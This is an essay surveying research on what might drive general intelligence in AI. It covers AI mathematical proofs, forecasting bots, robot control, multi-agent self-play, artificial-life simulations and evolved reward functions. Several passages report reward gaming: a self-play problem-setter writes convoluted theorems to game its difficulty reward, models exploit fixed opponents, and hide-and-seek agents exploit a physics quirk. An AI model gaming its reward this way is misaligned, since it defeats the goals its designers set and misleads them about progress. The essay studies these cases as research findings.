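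Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he was combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs for six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general version on 16 November. The proof leaves little doubt that a model can carry out an extremely long piece of original reasoning, but it's weaker evidence that Claude could have chosen the approach alone.

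It also drew on a wide range of mathematics. SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) reports that, by file size, 23% of the code concerns arithmetic and algebraic geometry, 18% representation theory, and 0.5% analytic number theory, the field most closely associated with the hypothesis. File size is a rough measure, because some fields need much more groundwork in Lean than others. Still, few people know all these fields well, and a model can learn about them all from the same body of text.

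OpenAI's results from October involved less human guidance. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that one unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single standard prompt. It produced results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

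Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples. A model could find some counterexamples by trying huge numbers of cases, whereas a general proof usually needs an idea that covers all cases. We might learn more about what the model's training lacks from its failures, but OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model couldn't solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes.

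The results also include important problems. Leech and colleagues count among them 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems, and rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. Models other than OpenAI's are making similar progress. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Only a few years earlier, people were mocking such models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

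Human ancestors didn't need number theory to survive, so human mathematical ability is presumably a by-product of selection for something else. Models got theirs more directly, from mathematical writing and problems with checkable answers. Commenting on the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky (quoted by Mowshowitz) says the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Mathematics is the easiest subject to test, so it shows this kind of training at its best. To find out how general the resulting ability is, we have to look at tasks that are harder to check or further from text.

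### Forecasting and robots

Forecasting is a useful case because nobody can check an answer until the event happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

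Four of the ten professionals in Wilson's ranking beat every individual bot, so the best individual forecasters are still people. But the speed of the change persuaded at least one sceptic, de Neufville. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argued that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He now thinks they are close to the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the answer, though Wilson's scores also support his view.

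Robot control is further from text. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports clear successes in the same humanoid test in which no model could load the laundry. The models controlled the robot by writing and running code. Each model practised a task five times, could keep only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart.

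Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot skill, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. On five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Robots remain slow, and most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

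These results are harder to explain as narrow training than the results in mathematics. They would be weaker evidence if AI companies had trained the models on robot control, which is hard to rule out because the companies publish little about what they train on. Still, the models got this far without hunger or a body of their own, which is further than many supporters of embodiment would have expected.

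### Learning on the job

The best argument that human text and checkable tasks are not enough starts with what happens after training. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports the complaint that companies have to guide models repeatedly, as if they were new employees every day. Much of what makes an experienced employee useful, such as knowing which customers are exceptions to the rule, exists only in people's heads. The article also cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, of whom 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had helped their organisation's earnings. Earnings depend on many other things, so the survey can't show how much of the difference comes from models that don't learn at work.

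If the same model could close a gap with better memory, tools or data, and no change in what its training rewards, the gap doesn't come from a missing pressure. Most people working on this problem expect to solve it in roughly that way. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist of Devotion AI Labs, which sells a remedy of that kind, told Tech.eu that the problem mainly comes from how companies design and deploy AI systems and may not be a basic limit of the architecture.

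Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes another form of offline "sleep", which Google researchers published in October 2026. The model moves new information into weights it wasn't using before, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. It then generates examples that mix knowledge from different subjects and trains on the best of them. When the model learned several unfamiliar languages one after another, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while ordinary further training caused forgetting.

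Sutton thinks there is a more basic problem. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Yet he also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old learning, "totally curable" with a better learning algorithm, so even his remedy includes a change to the optimiser.

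Memory may not be enough, though, because a model also has to learn what is worth remembering, and a typical training task ends before that matters. Suppose a model writes a note in its first week on a job, and the note prevents a mistake in the sixth. Training can reward the note only if the task lasts, or simulates, at least six weeks. DeepMind's AdA learned to experiment because later attempts at the same task counted toward its reward. Longer tasks of this kind would add a pressure that most checkable tasks lack, without requiring hunger or fear.

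### Very long projects

Small error rates compound over long projects. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one error ruins the project, it will complete a 500-step project only about 0.7% of the time. If it can detect each failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, it will complete the project about 95% of the time.

This would help explain why models can write very long proofs in Lean but struggle to run a robot through an afternoon's work in a café. Lean reports a faulty step immediately, while a robot that puts a cup down slightly off-centre may get no sign of the error until the drink spills.

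*Robots' Last Exam*, a test first published in November 2026, asks models to complete whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. None of the nine models completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a simulated robot with a body and two arms, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. On separate, shorter tasks with everything set up in advance, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46 of 80.

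The difference between those scores doesn't by itself show that the models can't plan. If a job has five steps and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 46/80, it will complete the whole job about once in 16 tries. In an easier version of the test, where models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 jobs. It had to plan much the same work in both versions, so at least some of its failures in the harder one came from trouble controlling the body.

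Better tools can also make a big difference. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With better control software, which let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. It's less clear that better tools alone would fix the laundry and dishwasher tasks, where the models had trouble grasping objects. Practice with hands might help more, and would mean changing the training environment but not necessarily the objective.

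### Learning from a few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a learner learns from each example. Language models read far more text than a person could hear in a lifetime, so they look much less efficient than people. Once trained, though, they can learn quickly. Five practice runs were enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to play new melodies perfectly in new rooms, although it presumably already knew a lot about pianos. The same amount of practice didn't teach any model to put laundry into a washing machine.

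A person might manage the laundry on the first attempt, but only after years of practice using their hands, and evolution shaped both those hands and the brain that controls them. So we can't use this comparison to judge how efficiently each learner would learn from the same starting point.

Of the three gaps, this one looks most like a missing pressure. Pretraining penalises prediction errors but doesn't penalise a model for needing a million examples when ten might be enough. Natural selection penalised slow learning in humans because people have little time to learn. Text prediction rewards some fast learning. If a novel defines an invented word on page 3, a model that learns it immediately will make better predictions on page 4. But the reward ends with the text, so a model can become good at using new words within a novel without becoming good at retaining them permanently.

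Designers could also reward efficient, lasting learning by testing what a model retains from a few examples. Better architectures might also help without a change of objective, as Byrnes expected in 2020. Nobody has trained the same architecture with and without this reward and compared the results on unfamiliar tasks, which would separate the two explanations.

### Finding the next problem

People chose all 4,000 problems in OpenAI's experiment, and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians develop taste while struggling with old problems and use it to come up with new ones. A proof checker can't grade taste because it accepts a dull theorem as readily as an important one, so training on proofs alone puts little pressure on a model to look for questions worth answering.

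Defector also points out that physics relies on experiments, and that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence that models lack an ability, since human physicists haven't found such a theory either, and both may need more data. Defector's point about questions is stronger, although a model that has only received problems from people hasn't had much chance to show whether it can pose good ones. People still write most of the problems, or the programs that generate them, and they have to keep finding harder ones as models improve.

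## The view that the pressure must come from other agents and open-ended worlds

AI researchers had trouble finding enough hard problems long before language models. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind call this the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). An agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers who want a cleverer agent have to keep building new environments. Leibo and colleagues propose letting agents create problems for one another instead.

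Their example starts with one player putting black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The goal is still to surround territory, but each good move now gives the other player a new problem.

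### How rivals and partners create new problems

An autocurriculum is a sequence of learning tasks that arises without a teacher, because several agents keep adapting to one another. When one agent changes its strategy, the other agents' strategies may stop working. Those agents then have to try something new to do as well as before, so they explore even if they have no curiosity.

Self-play is the simplest way to produce an autocurriculum. An agent plays against copies of itself, which get better as it does. This keeps it learning because, as with checkable tasks, it needs a mix of successes and failures. If an agent wins with probability p, the variance of its results is

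p(1 − p)

If an agent wins a game with probability p, the variance of the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An agent that improves against a fixed opponent soon wins nearly every game and has little left to learn from. If the opponent improves equally, the agent keeps winning about half its games.

But two players can keep adapting without getting any better. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors mostly chooses rock. The other learns to choose paper, so the first switches to scissors, and the second then switches to rock. Each change works for a while, but the players keep cycling through the same three moves. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play programs usually train against many older versions of themselves as well as the latest one, so that they don't forget how to beat an old strategy.

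Partners create problems too. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 3 units of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or 0.3, so he gains 0.7 by adding the cow, while the group as a whole loses 2. The herders could agree to punish anyone who adds a cow, but punishment takes time and causes quarrels, so each herder would rather leave it to somebody else. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one cooperation problem tends to create another, and that groups have to keep inventing rules and ways to enforce them.

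This view is close to the social account of human evolution and has a similar weakness, because many other animals also have rivals and partners. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans avoided cycling through the same strategies because they have an unusually long cultural memory. If this is right, other agents can supply the problems, but something also has to preserve what each generation learns.

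### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40%. At each later step, the hiders got 1 point if they were all out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers got the opposite score. Neither team got points for using boxes or ramps.

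The agents went through six strategies:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
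5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, so the box-riding surprised them. But they accept that the game probably has no seventh strategy, because the seekers have nothing left to use if the hiders lock everything in time. Competition can keep producing new strategies only while the world allows another response. Fewer strategies also appeared when the rooms and objects varied less from game to game.

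To see whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents that had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including returning to a starting point and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

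The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had learned to build shelters over six rounds of competition and had been building them for hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this task a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch. They could not readily use their skill in the new task, and Baker and colleagues suspect this was because the agents' skills were too entangled.

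### Worlds that get harder along with the agents

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that competition between agents can't be enough, and that the environment and eventually the reward have to change too. In a fixed environment, they argue, agents could compete forever at Go, or at pushing each other off a pedestal, without learning to write poetry or invent mathematics.

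Jeff Clune, who helped lead the work on POET, built a larger plan around this idea in *AI-GAs* (2019). He proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would automate most of the design of an intelligent machine. It would search for good network structures, good learning methods, and environments that teach useful skills. He considered the environments the hardest part and the least studied.

Clune's main evidence that such an algorithm could work is that evolution produced human minds without aiming at them. Each new species also created opportunities for others, as when gazelles gave cheetahs something to hunt and cheetahs gave microbes somewhere to live. But evolution ran across a whole planet, so the plan depends on finding a process that needs far fewer resources and still keeps producing new challenges. Clune admits that nobody knows all the ingredients that made evolution work. He also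 leaves open what the program that generates environments should be rewarded for.

POET is a small attempt at this part of the plan. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and then repeats three steps:

1. It copies a course that its walker can already handle and makes a small change, such as a wider gap, a taller stump or rougher ground. It keeps the new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. A score of 230 counts as success.
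2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the current walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step was essential for solving the hardest courses. One walker learned to cross flat ground without standing up fully. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled repeatedly but eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses they classed as extremely challenging.

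New walkers trained directly on three of POET's hard courses reached best scores of only 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 in five attempts at each. They learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stay there, because they lost 100 points for falling. Training on progressively harder courses often worked for the easier target courses but failed on the hardest, even with as much training as POET had used.

These results suggest that the best way to learn a hard skill may be to practise tasks that don't seem to lead to it. The stumps required a walker to stand up, which the flat course never did. The comparison favours POET, though, because Wang and colleagues chose courses that POET had already solved. Ordinary training might have solved some courses that POET never reached.

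POET could also change only the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness of the ground. As Clune points out, it could never produce a door, a game of chess or a mathematical problem. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to some environment, but POET trained each walker for its own course and didn't reward it for coping with many, so the result was a collection of specialists. DeepMind's XLand came closer to rewarding that breadth, because it trained one agent on a huge range of games.

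### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can write problems in code or ordinary language, so it can vary far more than gaps and stumps. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write short programs and solve puzzles about them. The model has to predict what a program will output for a given input, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program from a short description and some example inputs and outputs. The computer checks the answers by running the code, so nobody has to mark them.

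The model also earns a reward for setting a good puzzle. If a fraction s of its attempts at the puzzle succeed, the reward is

1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

and zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the model solves once earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. As the model improves, old puzzles stop earning anything and it has to write harder ones.

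This training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all its puzzles were about code. Models trained on coding problems chosen by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Larger models benefited more, with a gain of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

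Improving at mathematics by practising on code is better evidence of general ability than anything the hide-and-seek agents did. But the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code before they wrote any puzzles. The "zero" in the title refers only to the final stage of training. Another model of similar size, Llama 3.1, gained only about 3 points, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on what the model has already learned. Human problems also remained useful, since the best model trained on mathematical problems from people scored 45.8 in mathematics, compared with 39.1 for the 7-billion-weight coding model.

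In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by having it compete against itself instead of solving puzzles. It played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7. Training against fixed opponents failed because the model learned to exploit their weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the model applied habits from the games to mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

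However, Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, which is most of the gain. A three-card game can't contain much of the mathematics in those tests, so it more likely trained the model to make better use of what it had already learned from text. Self-play may be a good way to bring out such abilities, but a richer game wouldn't necessarily keep adding new ones. Tic-tac-toe can't keep adding them, because two good players always draw.

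The method was also fragile. Some games favor one side, so Liu and colleagues compared each player's result with the average for its side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps, and it did worse on other tasks.

### Why self-play stalls

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that sets its own problems stalls because the problem-setter learns to game its reward, though in principle such a model could keep improving forever. They trained a model on theorems in Lean. When they rewarded the problem-setter only for difficulty, it began writing long, convoluted theorems that were hard but taught the solver nothing useful. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or".

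Their remedy has two parts. The problem-setter has to write each new problem as a step towards a particular theorem that the solver can't yet prove. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, then scores how relevant and how clear the problem is. The problem-setter's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

where R_solve is high for problems that are hard but possible and R_guide is the Guide's score. Multiplying the two means that a convoluted problem earns little even if its difficulty is exactly right.

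After 200 rounds of training that included problems it set itself, a model with 7 billion weights had solved more of the roughly 3,300 target theorems than a model with 671 billion weights could solve in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had trained on its successes. Bailey and colleagues estimate that their method would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that setting its own problems can help a model reach chosen goals, but it didn't test whether the model became better at anything else.

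People also played a larger part in this than the word "self-play" suggests. They chose the target theorems, read the problems from a long trial run, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. So human judgement about which problems are worth solving still entered the training, even though no person wrote the individual problems.

Other work supports this view. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that self-play collapses unless the designers control which data enter training and tie the reward to something outside the model. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system with both safeguards. Its model sets an optimisation problem and turns it into a story, then tries to recover the mathematics and write working code from the story alone. Software checks the result. The model attempts each problem eight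 times and trains only on problems it solves at least once but not every time. About half of the training goes to problems it solved only once or twice.

These safeguards keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty, but they also limit how open-ended the process can be. A model can safely invent only the kinds of problem whose answers the software can check.

### Selection with no reward at all

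Natural selection works without a program to mark answers or a set of theorems to prove. Artificial life researchers have tried for decades to reproduce this on computers. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing resources. Those that copy themselves more successfully become more common. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' code to reproduce. Avida, a later system, also used self-copying programs that mutate. Neither system produced anything like animal intelligence, but both ran on computers with very little computing power by today's standards.

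*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger world. Its biggest simulation has a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and supports more than 60,000 agents. Each agent has its own small neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. The network has no memory, so an agent reacts only to what it senses at that moment.

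Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material of which their bodies consist. Every action uses some water and energy. An agent that runs short loses health and soon dies, and old age eventually kills the rest. A dead agent's resources return to the cell where it died. An agent that has collected enough can reproduce, and each weight w in its network passes to the child as

w′ = w + ε

where ε is a small random number with a standard deviation of 0.03. The agents have no reward and do no learning during their lives. Networks that happen to find enough food and water leave more copies.

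In one set of experiments, the world was a beach with water on one side and dry land on the other. In a typical run, the agents could sense only their own bodies and the cell they stood on. Those on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of the agents in the water wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died. Each of these deaths moved biomass from the water to the land, until too little was left in the water to feed the population. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

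Bejjani and colleagues then gave the agents a compass. The population shrank at first, as before, but after about 150,000 steps some agents were walking inland to collect the biomass and returning to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps.

The table shows how often this happened in worlds of different sizes, with four runs of each kind. Bejjani and colleagues counted a population as collecting food inland if the loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

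| Width of world, in cells | Agents at the start | With compass: collected food inland | With compass: died out | Without compass: collected food inland | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
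| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs is a small number, but a further comparison of 192 runs found the same pattern. Populations in worlds 512 cells wide died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate of populations in worlds 128 cells wide, and started collecting food inland at about six times the rate. Populations with a compass started collecting food inland at about 35 times the rate of those without one.

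Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world is more reliable only because it averages out the luck of many small ones. They compared 4 worlds 512 cells wide with 16 worlds half as wide and 64 worlds a quarter as wide, keeping the total area and number of starting agents the same. Agents with a compass collected food inland in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle ones. In the smallest worlds they did so much less reliably, and many populations died out. One large world was therefore more reliable than many small ones with the same total area. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, explains in John's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (2026) that a large population is less likely to die out from an early accident and has more time to recover.

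### Vision and attack

In a second set of experiments, the whole world was ocean and the agents could attack. An attack killed every agent in the nine cells in front of the attacker, and the attacker could then eat what they left behind. Some agents could also see the seven-by-seven patch of cells around them. In worlds 512 cells wide, populations with vision averaged 16,345 agents, compared with 7,323 for those without. Agents with vision spent 53% of their actions eating and 26% moving, while blind agents spent 40% eating and 42% moving.

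Agents with vision also attacked less often but more accurately. Attacks made up 1.5% of their actions and killed about 0.75 agents each, compared with 4.5% and about 0.38 for blind agents. This looks like the beginning of hunting, but Bejjani and colleagues warn that kill rates can mislead, because blind agents sometimes crowded together and an agent in a crowd can kill its neighbours without aiming. The agents' response to weaker attacks is better evidence that selection shaped attacking. When an attack did only half as much damage, the agents attacked much less, and the population grew.

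The behaviours are simple. An agent with a compass can get back from the beach by always walking in the same direction. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the agents' success depends on having such a simple rule, and results from four other landscapes support this. On an island or a strip of land between two seas, walking straight east or west always leads to water, and agents with a compass learned to collect food inland in all eight runs. Around a lake or a channel, where no such rule works, they learned to do so in only five of eight.

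The team wants to find out what an environment and its inhabitants need for a particular behaviour to evolve. Walsman says the project isn't meant to provide a new way to engineer AI in the near term. The paper goes a little further and suggests that ecological pressure could be a natural route to increasingly intelligent agents. But selection without a reward has an obvious drawback as a way to build a product, because nobody can specify what it will produce. Walsman doesn't know whether something as clever as an octopus would need a huge world or could evolve in a small, well-designed one.

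### From skills to general intelligence

If general intelligence is the ability to learn a wide range of new tasks, Bejjani and colleagues' agents can't have it, because they can't learn at all. Their networks stay the same from birth to death, and they have no memory in which to keep a discovery. The simulation has an outer loop but no inner loop. A larger world could produce better instincts, but an agent that met a new kind of food would have no way to remember whether it was worth eating.

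Memory would be easy to add, but it isn't clear that selection would favour using it. If the beach stays the same for thousands of generations, following an inherited rule for finding the water takes less effort and is safer than learning the way afresh. Other agents could provide the kind of change that makes learning useful, if each agent had to work out its opponents' habits during its own life. Opponents did keep changing in hide-and-seek, but agents had little need to learn during a game because training could adjust them to their rivals between games.

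Language models already had broad abilities before anyone tried these forms of self-play on them, so it is hard to defend the claim that the pressure *must* come from other agents. Rivals and self-set problems are more plausible as a way to continue training once problems written by people run out. Training on code puzzles and simple games has improved models' mathematics, which is encouraging, but the models were small, the training was fairly short, and the gains are mostly in subjects with clear answers.

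A better test would give several copies of one language model the same amount of further training. One copy could work on a fixed set of human problems, another on problems it writes itself, and a third in a world with rivals and partners that also learn. Researchers could then compare them on tasks unlike any they had practised, such as running a small business or learning an unfamiliar craft. Liu and colleagues took a small step toward this by comparing self-play with training against fixed opponents and training on copied games, but all their versions trained on the same few games, and none trained in a world that kept changing.

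## The view that AI needs built-in drives like those evolution gave animals

The simulated agents that evolved to collect food on a beach needed no reward because they never learned during their lives. An animal that does learn needs feedback, while it is still alive, on whether it is doing well, and natural selection can't provide this because it works through births and deaths. This is the usual explanation for why animals evolved built-in rewards, such as the taste of food and the relief of a drink. Some researchers think AI will need something similar before it can learn as broadly as people do.

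### Death as a teacher

A forager who has four children in 30 years is awake for roughly 175,000 hours. If births were her only reward, she would get one about every 44,000 waking hours and would have to work out which of her actions had helped. Death would be even less useful as a learning signal, because she couldn't act on it afterward.

Around 1990, the computer scientist David Ackley turned this into a research problem. According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, he was looking for the least informative teacher from which anything could still learn, and decided it was death. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) then asked whether simulated creatures could learn during their lives with only natural selection as feedback.

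They gave each creature two small neural networks. The action network chooses its moves. The evaluation network takes in what the creature senses and produces a single number for how good its situation is. Children inherit both networks with small random changes. During a creature's life its evaluation network stays fixed, while its action network learns from the reward

r = E(x_t) − E(x_{t−1})

where x_t is what the creature senses at step t and E is the evaluation network's output. If a move makes E rise, the creature becomes more likely to repeat that move in similar situations. A creature whose evaluation network gives high numbers near plants will learn to find plants. If the network gives high numbers near carnivores, the creature will learn to approach them and probably die without leaving children. Selection therefore shapes what the creatures like, and this shapes what they learn.

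Ackley and Littman found that populations that both evolved and learned did better than those that only evolved or only learned. They published few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind (*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each trial ended when every creature had died or after 2,000 steps.

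| What changed the creatures' networks | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Nothing (random networks that stayed fixed) | 905 |
| No networks (creatures moved at random) | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The original result held up, but evolution added only 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. The 2,000-step limit probably gave evolution too few generations to have much effect, since Kelly reports that successful individuals in the original world lived for up to 25,000 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules. Creatures with these rules survived for 1,149 steps with learning alone, so in this test a better learner improved survival more than evolved goals did.

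Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, give a more general argument for innate rewards. If an animal learns what to value, some other evaluation has to guide that learning. If that evaluation is also learned, it needs another to guide it, and so on, so at least one evaluation must be innate. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that AI needs animal-like drives. A language model already has an innate evaluation, because it doesn't learn the penalty for a bad prediction.

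Batali and Grundy also point out that Ackley and Littman made the evolutionary problem easy by feeding each creature's health and energy directly into its evaluation network. These two quantities decided which creatures reproduced and which died. Batali and Grundy gave their own simulated agents no such inputs, and some populations still evolved evaluations that were accurate enough to guide learning. These evaluations also distorted the world in systematic ways, but the distortions often made the agents' behaviour better suited to it, which suggests that a useful drive doesn't have to measure fitness accurately.

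### The reward that leads to the most fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the idea precise by defining an optimal reward function. This is the reward whose pursuit gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness. A longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues), writes it as

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

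Here R is the set of candidate reward functions and A is the learner. To test a candidate r, a researcher draws a world M from the range of worlds P that the learner might face. The learner spends a lifetime in that world trying to maximize r. The researcher then scores the learner's whole life history h with the fitness function F. The candidate with the highest average fitness over many such lives is r*.

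The learner never receives F itself. One of the candidates in R rewards the learner for fitness as it occurs, so r* must do at least as well as that candidate on average, and the main question is whether it does better.

Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough", which is compatible with the idea of built-in drives. A single measure such as fitness may be enough to define success, even if a learner would succeed more often by pursuing something else.

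### A creature that has to drink before it can eat

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this in a world of 6 by 6 squares, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps connecting them. One corner has food and another has water. These locations stay the same within a life but change from one life to the next. The creature can move, eat or drink.

Eating stops the creature's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking stops its thirst for about ten steps on average, because thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the creature can't eat while it is thirsty.

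The creature learns by Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the new situation, b is any action available there, and α sets how fast the creature learns. Later rewards count for slightly less because γ is 0.99. Each situation consists of the creature's position, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty.

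Each candidate reward function gives one number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, in lives of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

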